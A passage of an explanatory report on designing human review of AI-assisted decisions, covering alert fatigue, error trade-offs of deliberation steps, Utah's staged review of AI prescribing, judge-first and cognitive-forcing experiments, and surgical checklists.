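Hospital prescribing software has long interrupted doctors with frequent warnings about doses, allergies and drug interactions. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), clinicians in different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. The review also reports that clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient visit rose, which is known as alert fatigue.

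Careful clinicians can still have a high override rate. At one large medical centre in the review, the system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and later analysis classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. A perfect doctor would therefore have dismissed about 44 of the 48. The danger was that clinicians would also dismiss the other four, which looked much the same and were mixed in with the rest. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept it.

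*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains that with enough false alarms, overriding becomes a habit and clinicians also miss the true warnings. This is the opposite of automation bias, but in both, people have stopped examining the individual case. Requiring a reason for each override would probably not help, because a doctor who dismisses 40 alerts a day can also learn to pick the first reason on the list.

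Making fewer steps compulsory seems more promising. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) studied a specialty hospital whose software used three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1%. Only about 3% of the alerts were mandatory. The comparison was not randomised, and the hospital assigned different kinds of problem to different levels, so the firmness of the alert cannot explain the whole difference. Stopping a prescription also doesn't show that the doctor thought about it. But an organisation shouldn't count a reminder as a safeguard if people ignore it 99 times in 100.

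Better targeting can help too. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied warnings about common painkillers that appeared only for patients with certain gene variants. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), a far higher rate than is usual for drug interaction alerts. Acceptance was 96% in emergency care but 43% in rheumatology. The patient's history made an even larger difference. Clinicians accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that the earlier prescription had done no harm. Whether or not they were right, the hospital could use a different prompt for these patients, such as a question about side effects last time, and keep the firm warning for new users.

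These alerts mostly apply fixed rules and require a click, so the figures do not transfer directly to a reasoning step that takes several minutes. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* notes that clinicians generally favour having the alerts, and attributes high override rates to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

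### Counting the errors a step prevents and creates

Requiring a deliberation step in too many cases tires reviewers. They will also sometimes overturn correct AI outputs, which can make the step harmful overall even if everyone carries it out sincerely.

In an invented example, an organisation makes 10,000 decisions with AI, and the AI is wrong in 500 (5%) of them. Without a deliberation step, reviewers correct 40% of the wrong outputs. With it, they correct 55%, which averts 75 errors. But the step also leads them to overturn 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which creates 95 errors. The organisation ends up with 20 more errors than it would have had without the step, which takes 667 hours at four minutes a case.

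Now suppose it limits the step to the 1,000 cases where the AI is least certain, and the AI is wrong in 25% of them. The step then prevents 37.5 errors and creates 7.5.

| | All 10,000 cases | 1,000 least certain | Other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Errors averted | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Errors created | 95 | 7.5 | 87.5 |
| Net change in errors | 20 more | 30 fewer | 50 more |
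| Reviewers' time | 667 hours | 67 hours | 600 hours |

The general formula is:

net errors averted = N × [e × g − (1 − e) × h]

Here N is the number of cases, e is the AI's error rate, g is the increase in the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and h is the increase in the share of correct outputs that they overturn. The step breaks even when e = h ÷ (g + h). With the figures above, that is 0.01 ÷ 0.16, or 6.25%. The step reduces errors only in groups of cases where the AI is wrong more often than that. As AI systems improve, the step will reduce errors in fewer groups, unless it is also improved so that reviewers overturn fewer correct outputs.

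The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but they often are not. If a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up scan, a hospital could justify the step for the other 9,000 cases as well. In those cases, the step would avert 37.5 errors and create 87.5, so it reduces total harm if an averted error is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a created one. The hospital would still need 600 hours of staff time, which might prevent more harm if spent on something else.

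The weakest assumption in the example is that the step works equally well in all cases. Cases that confuse the AI may confuse people too, so the improvement in the uncertain group could be smaller than 15 percentage points, although at an error rate of 25% the step breaks even with an improvement of 3 points. An organisation can estimate g and h in a trial, but the trial must include correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because any step that encourages suspicion will look successful if the trial contains only planted errors.

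### Triggers that learn when to intervene

A fixed confidence threshold is the same for every reviewer and question, whereas an adaptive trigger uses past results to choose what to do in each situation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, built an adaptive trigger for a task in which members of the public chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. On each question, the software could give no help, show only an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or let the participant ask for help.

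The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help more or less at random. They then sorted the results into 64 possible situations, defined by the topic, the person's knowledge, how much they liked effortful thinking, and whether the AI was right. To maximise accuracy, the software picked the kind of help that worked best in each situation. It usually showed the recommendation when the AI was right and often withheld it when the AI was wrong.

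In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this policy led to more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. Some groups outperformed the AI. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking got 75% of answers right with adaptive help, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone.

The researchers told the software when the AI was wrong, which is information that no working system has. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A hospital would have to use an estimate of uncertainty instead, and the benefit would shrink whenever the estimate was off. The gains in accuracy also came mainly from withholding bad advice rather than from making people think harder about it. Withholding bad advice may be an excellent way to reduce errors, but it would not satisfy a rule that requires people to reason.

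If an organisation makes deliberation optional, the people who need it most may be the least likely to choose it. In the experiments, when help was available on request, people who disliked effortful thinking asked to see it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those who enjoyed it.

An adaptive trigger is also harder to audit. A lender can explain that it reviews every refusal above a certain amount, but it may struggle to explain why it reviewed one applicant's file and not a similar one. If the policy is learned from past data, as in this study, someone can at least inspect it before it is used. The lender could then keep that version unchanged for a set period, log the reason for each review it triggers, and also review a random sample of files.

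### Where a pause should be compulsory or forbidden

Some proposals use the domain to decide when to require deliberation. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue for compulsory friction in high-stakes work that calls for judgment, including health care and the courts. The person would see conflicting arguments from several AI systems and have to settle the dispute. Xu, Shen and colleagues would prohibit this friction in low-stakes searches for information, and where a person would have no time to override the system and a delay could be fatal.

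Most institutions make decisions in both categories. A hospital both resuscitates patients and schedules hip replacements, and a judge may decide on bail and on an adjournment in the same morning. The domain is therefore less useful for choosing where to require deliberation than how much harm a few minutes' delay would cause and whether anyone can reverse the decision later. Someone who is bleeding heavily needs treatment at once, but a patient about to start a long course of a risky drug can nearly always wait while a doctor considers an alternative.

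Staff can do much of the thinking for emergencies in advance. An intensive care unit might agree which AI warnings nurses should act on immediately and which need a doctor's judgment, and review the cases afterwards. The hospital also needs to record when staff skip deliberation because a case is urgent, and check those records occasionally, because overworked staff otherwise have a strong incentive to call routine decisions urgent.

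Xu and colleagues also suggest that friction helps up to a point and then backfires, because people who cannot cope with the added load go back to accepting the AI's answer. They expect that point to depend on expertise. They propose this as a hypothesis for future research, but experience with drug alerts makes it plausible.

### Review that loosens in stages in Utah

An organisation that introduces a new AI system does not yet know the system's error rate, so it cannot do the calculation above. One response is to review every case at first, then relax the review as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot runs until 5 October 2027 and covers adults only. The app uses images of the face and structured clinical data to choose from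 treatments approved in advance. It cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Leib, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

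Only the first stage puts a person at the decision point. From the second stage on, the patient may already be using the cream when the physician opens the file. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, calls the state's programme controversial and notes that its new pilots could eventually provide care without human review. Forgoing physician review before treatment may be reasonable for mild acne and a short list of creams, because most mistakes will be minor and reversible, and patients can message a physician at any time.

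According to Leib, moving to the next stage requires at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Both numerical tests are weaker than they sound. The physicians are reviewing a prescription that the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may be due to anchoring. The company also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the system would pass the agreement test by performing as it did then. Seeing no serious events in 100 patients does not rule out a rare one. As a rule of thumb, if nothing happens in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500.

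Utah set stricter requirements for Legion, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterwards. Physicians and the AI must agree on more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second before monthly random sampling begins. At every stage, the AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

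The state has kept some of its other protections while allowing this flexibility. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes. The state also cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

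A lender or hospital that copies the staged approach should allow for tightening review as well as loosening it. It should return the system to an earlier stage when the model is updated, the patient group changes or errors rise in the random sample. It could also ask one of the two first-stage reviewers to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, which would make the agreement figure more informative.

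## Having the person judge before the AI's answer is shown

One of Utah's two first-stage physicians could choose an acne treatment before seeing the app's choice. This judge-first order is meant to prevent anchoring. In experiments, people's first judgments are better than the judgments they make after seeing a wrong AI output. But people often abandon a correct first judgment when the AI's output contradicts it, and in several experiments their final decisions were no better than when they saw the AI's output first.

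### How the procedure works

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, used a complete version of the procedure with half of their participants, who were physicians and final-year medical students. These participants read a short description of a patient and played a recording of the patient's heart as often as they liked. They classified the sound as normal or abnormal and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They saw the AI's classification only after this. They could then replay the recording before classifying the sound and rating their confidence again. The researchers kept both answers.

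A hospital or lender that has people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer has to decide what to hide, what to record, when to reveal the answer, and whether people may then change their judgment.

The software must hide the AI's output and anything that reveals it. If the AI moves urgent scans to the top of the list, the radiologist knows roughly what it found before opening the first one. A red border on a loan file causes the same problem.

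The person's first entry should use the same terms as the AI's output so that the two can be compared. For a heart sound, "abnormal, fairly confident" is enough. A loan officer might enter a provisional decision and an estimated chance of default. An entry such as "file reviewed" would not commit the officer to a judgment.

The software should lock and timestamp the person's first judgment when they save it, and only then show the AI's answer. People should still be free to revise their decision in a second entry, because the AI is often right and a ban on revision would waste its help. If a rule also requires a reason at this point, it should require one whether or not the person has changed their mind, so that neither choice saves work. Auditors can also use the two entries to help check whether the first judgment was real.

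Public offices often show officials the AI's answer before they have made their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it, so they never have to state a view of their own. They disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk reoffended. The system does not show officials this reoffending rate.

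### The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing

Much of the interest in forcing people to think before they accept an AI's answer goes back to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

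Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three used cognitive forcing. In the judge-first design, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could update their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. A further group had no AI.

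| Share of answers | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right ingredient removed | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removal and replacement both right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: right ingredient removed | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing substantially reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient, from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did far better on the same questions. When the researchers counted only people who had copied the AI's whole answer, including the replacement, the difference between forcing and immediate suggestions was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

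Across all the questions, forcing barely improved performance. Since people in the forcing designs did much better when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out with an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. With a more accurate AI, the losses could easily outweigh the gains.

The experiment also gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over making them wait for the AI's answer or press a button to see it, since the three designs did not differ significantly. Its main result is an average of all three, so it does not prove that judging first works on its own.

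Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, although both differences could be due to chance. The more people trusted or liked a system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An employer who chooses software based on which version staff prefer may therefore choose the one that produces the most overreliance.

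Professionals may be more patient than online workers. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that people in health care and law may accept extra effort more readily, while consumers typically abandon systems that demand it. This is an expectation, and doctors' habit of dismissing drug alerts suggests that their patience is limited too.

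### Who benefits from having to think

Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, a stable personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They compared high and low scorers.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, which named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among high scorers. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier question of which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers.

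People with a high need for cognition were also more accurate to begin with, so cognitive forcing can widen the gap in accuracy between coworkers. In later work on adaptive support, Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that these people also benefit more when the AI gives an explanation without a recommendation. A hospital that tests a judge-first rule only on enthusiastic volunteers is therefore likely to overestimate how much it will help the whole staff.

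### Tests with a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues tested the order under much harder conditions, randomly assigning 48 people, 18 of them final-year students, to judge before or after seeing the AI's answer. All learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They classified 40 heart sounds in four blocks of ten, while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

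Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI, and the overreliance rates were 48% and 35%.

Individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But judging first did not protect participants. Their unaided first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so they had recorded better answers and then abandoned them.

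Only three people in each group mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 38% said they had noticed a decline. In the first block, when the AI was still 90% accurate, participants did worse than the AI because they overruled some of its correct answers.

The heart-sound test was artificial in some ways. Participants could not examine the patient or look at other results, and few real systems go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. But a slower decline might be even harder to notice, and doctors in a clinic have less time.

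Lay people judging criminal cases behaved similarly. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right at first, but only 43% were right after seeing it. Among those who saw the assessment before making any judgment, 34% were right, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

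Most of those who ended up wrong had not adopted the AI's verdict. Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten agreed with the AI at the end, while 32 chose "medium". Those 32 seem to have treated the AI's verdict as additional evidence and compromised, even though the statements pointed clearly one way. Counting only full agreement with the AI would have missed this effect.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had people rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment and 28 among those who had. This confirms that a wrong output pulls people's judgment towards it. It does not show that judging first protects the final decision, because the average of 18 comes from ratings made before people saw the AI's assessment.

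Forcing also did not work in an experiment on psychiatric emergencies, reported by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) in *Scientific Reports*. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, the 373 participants judged the risk of violence with the help of biased AI recommendations. All three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of that bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

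In a different setting, Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no clear benefit from forcing. They had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without a warning, people followed 72% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

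Some evidence favours having people judge first. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who estimated both before and after seeing the algorithm's figure were more accurate than those who saw the figure first or not at all. A numerical estimate may be easier to combine with advice than a yes-or-no verdict, because a person can move part of the way towards a sound figure without giving up their own view.

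### Practising without the AI first

Having staff work without the AI for a while before switching it on might give an employer the same protection more cheaply. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with 197 people, who classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI was reliable except on samples with a 40/60 split, which it always got wrong.

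People who started without the AI misclassified 7% of those samples. Once they received the AI's recommendations, their error rate on samples of the same kind rose to 37%, even though they had just shown that they could do the task and the correct answer was still visible in the image. Of all participants, 81% said that they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

Participants in this study did not record a judgment on each sample before seeing the AI's answer, so it did not test a judge-first order. The study does show that demonstrated skill alone is a poor safeguard. A training course or an annual test taken without AI could leave a hospital with the same problem.

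The other half of the participants worked with the AI first and then without it. Their error rate on the difficult samples was 37% with the AI and still 33% without it. They also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's earlier mistakes. In a similar experiment by Vicente and Matute, the error rate fell further after the AI was removed, from 35% to 18%, but remained well above the 5% error rate among people who had never used the AI.

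People can absorb an AI's bias over time, which is a serious problem for judge-first rules in long-term use. A radiologist who has worked with the same software for two years may record a first judgment before seeing its output and still repeat its typical mistakes, because hiding the output for one case does not erase what the radiologist has learned from thousands of others. Warnings may reduce the effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three later experiments with simulated tissue samples, in which telling people that the AI could err made them less likely to take on its bias.

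### Why people give up a correct first judgment

Changing one's mind can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a doctor classifies heart sounds correctly 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and there are only two possible answers, then whenever they disagree:

chance that the AI is right = a × (1 − p) ÷ [a × (1 − p) + (1 − a) × p]

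Here a is the AI's accuracy and p is the doctor's. With these figures, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree is 86%, so the doctor should usually switch. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the chance is only 20%, and the doctor should usually stand firm. The doctor can't tell from a single disagreement which situation applies, because judging first gives an independent view of the patient but not of how well the AI is working.

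Schlicker and colleagues found signs of this. As the AI got worse, participants lost confidence in their own first answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. The researchers tentatively suggest that because the AI was advertised as 96% accurate, people blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements with it. This fits another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw the prediction of a program they knew to be 68% accurate. They changed only a minority of their predictions.

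An organisation can act on this by telling staff how accurate the AI has been recently on their own cases, instead of repeating the developer's validation figure. It can also watch for a rise in disagreements between first judgments and AI outputs. With the same 80% accurate doctor, the two would differ in 26% of cases if the AI was 90% accurate, and in 50% if its accuracy fell to 50%. A hospital could see that change in its weekly figures even if no physician noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better able than busy physicians to detect a malfunction.

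They also mention that doctors who regularly make an unaided assessment may keep diagnostic skills they would otherwise lose, a benefit that accuracy figures would not show. Judging first makes each case take longer, but keeping those skills could justify it for trainees, or for a share of cases, even where it does not reduce errors right away.

### Live consultations

Having the person judge first suits tasks in which all the evidence is available before the AI's answer is shown. This order is harder to use in a consultation, because the doctor forms and revises a diagnosis while the patient is talking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a tool that listens to the conversation and continuously displays possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations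 with simulated patients, some with the tool and some without. The study team included the tool's maker, Medsys AI.

With the tool, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. In the other consultations, where the tool ran unseen, doctors made the same mistake as the tool 39% of the time, so the 56% doesn't by itself show heavy overreliance. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

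Many apparent cases of overreliance may be mistakes the doctor would have made anyway, and recording the doctor's first judgment would reveal them. A clinic could hide the AI's diagnoses until the doctor has entered a provisional list, but still show the AI's suggested questions, which lose most of their value once the patient has left. Some of those questions would give away some of the AI's diagnoses, so the doctor's first judgment would be only partly independent.

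### Mammography

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have worked under a rule of judging before seeing the computer's output for longer than most professionals. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, which marked suspicious areas on the image. Its labelling told radiologists to read the mammogram unaided before looking at the marks. They were also not supposed to drop their own finding just because the software had not marked it.

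The second instruction lets radiologists add a finding because of the software, but not remove one. This protects a correct first judgment when the software misses a cancer, but leads to more false alarms. It would have helped less in the heart-sound experiment, where most of the AI's errors before the last block were false alarms. Both instructions also relied on radiologists to follow them, whereas software can enforce the order by locking the first reading.

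AI can influence a screening programme before any radiologist opens the images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. The AI first gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and highlighted suspicious findings for them. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists without AI, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

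These results strongly support using AI in screening, but they do not show when the radiologist should see its output, because the trial compared two whole procedures and did not randomise the order of reading. A locked first reading might have caught more of the AI's mistakes or led radiologists to dismiss more of its correct findings. A screening programme could test this by randomising the order within the AI-supported procedure. Until one does, the old labelling is a poor reason to impose an unaided first reading on a programme that already performs well without it.

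### Showing a flag instead of a recommendation

A designer can also change what the AI's output says without changing when it is shown. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

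Some participants decided without AI. Others saw either a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or a descriptive flag showing that the model had detected a risk of violence, with no advice on what to do. For some participants, the model was biased and suggested the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men.

Without AI, participants treated the groups alike. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The other participants showed similar disparities. With biased flags, the differences were not statistically significant among either clinicians or the other participants.

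Flags may work better than recommendations because the person still has to decide whether the risk justifies calling the police. But the evidence does not rule out a considerable remaining bias. With biased flags, clinicians' odds ratio for African-American men was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.65), and that range includes the 1.54 found with recommendations.

Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. When it recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.74 times as high as when it did not. With flags instead of recommendations, the ratio was 1.57, and flags had no clear effect on the other participants. An organisation with a fair and accurate model would therefore lose some of the model's benefit by switching to flags. Adam and colleagues measured differences between groups and how far people followed the model, but not whether each decision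 was right, so their results cannot show whether that loss is worthwhile.

People can respond to a flag without reasoning about the case, but a system could show the flag after they record a first judgment. A loan officer might enter a provisional approval and then see a flag saying that the applicant's stated income does not match the bank statements. With that message, unlike the word "refuse", the officer knows what to check and can find out whether it is true. Adam and colleagues did not test this combination, and their flags named a risk without giving evidence for it. A lender would need to test it on files with known answers, including some where the flag is wrong.

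## Using checklists, time-outs and prompts to consider alternatives

An organisation can also leave the AI's answer on the screen and make people answer questions about the case before they act on that answer. Some questions check facts, such as whether this is the right patient. The evidence that such checks prevent harm is encouraging but disputed. Other questions are meant to change how a person reasons, and in most trials they have not made decisions more accurate. The main exception is deliberate reflection, in which a person compares several possible answers and looks for evidence against them. It has mostly helped doctors who already knew enough medicine to answer the questions well.

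### A sample diagnostic time-out

Suppose an AI tool suggests asthma for a 24-year-old who is coughing and short of breath, and four weeks of inhaler treatment do not help. The doctor may start wondering which drug to add. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* recommends a diagnostic time-out at this point, because the patient may not have asthma. The doctor could use the time-out to answer four questions.

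| Question | A useful answer in this case | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| What else could this be? | A mass in the chest that presses on the airway | Settling on the first plausible diagnosis |
| What does not fit? | The inhaler has not helped, and breathing is harder when the patient lies flat | Explaining away contrary evidence |
| What must not be missed? | Lymphoma, or a blood clot in the lung | Ending the search too early |
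| If asthma turns out to be wrong, why did we miss it? | Nobody took a chest X-ray, and the AI saw only the symptoms we typed in | Overconfidence |

The last question uses prospective hindsight, in which people imagine that their decision has proved wrong. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* suggests it for time-outs, including those a doctor takes after an interruption. The form should also ask which test or follow-up appointment would confirm or rule out the alternative, because writing down "lymphoma" helps the patient only if someone orders the scan.

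A failed treatment is a good trigger for a time-out. Treatments fail less often than doctors make diagnoses, so doctors are less likely to treat the time-out's questions as routine. This trigger also does not depend on the AI to detect that something is wrong.

### Checking a fact and changing someone's reasoning

A surgical team that asks aloud whether this is the right patient can check the wristband. The question "What else could this be?" is harder to answer, because a doctor who has the wrong diagnosis may not know enough to name the right one.

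Some checklists combine actions that a colleague could verify with mental steps. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes a checklist for doctors that includes taking a complete history themselves and arranging follow-up, but also forming initial hypotheses and pausing to reflect.

The success of checklists in surgery is weak evidence for a diagnostic time-out, because a surgical checklist could save lives by reminding a team to give an antibiotic, without improving anyone's reasoning. People who recommend checklists for diagnosis often cite that success, as Hartigan and colleagues do in their review of cognitive error.

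### The surgical safety checklist

In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell by almost half after eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization (WHO) 19-item surgical checklist. The WHO estimated that using the checklist worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks.

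Ontario announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and hospitals adopted one in response. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) was a much larger test, comparing more than 200,000 operations in three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced its checklist.

| | Before | After |
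|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Eight hospitals, deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals, complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals, deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death fell by 9% (95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise). The checklist may therefore have helped in Ontario, but any benefit was far smaller than the improvement in the eight hospitals.

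In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019), researchers from both studies argued about why their results differed. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who led the WHO work, objected that the Ontario figures included many low-risk day operations, such as eye surgery, and covered a period too soon after hospitals adopted the checklist. These objections explain only part of the gap, because deaths among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was also not statistically significant, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they used longer and shorter periods.

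Haynes and Gawande argue more convincingly that it mattered how hospitals introduced the checklist. Ontario did not require formal team training, although nearly all its hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with coaching and team training had 22% fewer deaths after inpatient surgery, while other hospitals in the state had no such change. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no similar fall among patients who did not have operations.

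Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. If many teams recorded the checklist as done when they had skipped or rushed it, the Ontario study measured the effect of requiring the checklist more than the effect of using it properly.

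David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the favourable studies compare hospitals or teams that differ in other ways. Hospitals that finish a demanding safety programme are probably better at improving care in general, and South Carolina as a whole saw no effect on deaths. In an extreme example, after a Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams completed it fully but rose by 57% for patients whose teams did not complete it at all. Skipping the checklist is unlikely to have caused this rise, since nobody had used one before it was introduced. Teams may have skipped it most often in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

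The one randomised trial cited in the debate, run in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths. Critics objected that the researchers had excluded patients whose teams did not comply. Other results are mixed too. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while the overall infection rate hardly changed.

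Even the sceptics want hospitals to keep the checklist, because it improves communication and gives nurses a larger role. But a mandate alone may not reduce deaths. *Optimizing ward rounds*, a meta-analysis of checklists for doctors' bedside rounds, found that they made complete documentation 78% more likely (95% confidence interval 51% to 111%). Their effect on deaths in hospital was uncertain (risk ratio 0.79, interval 0.57 to 1.09).

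### Trials of prompts meant to improve reasoning

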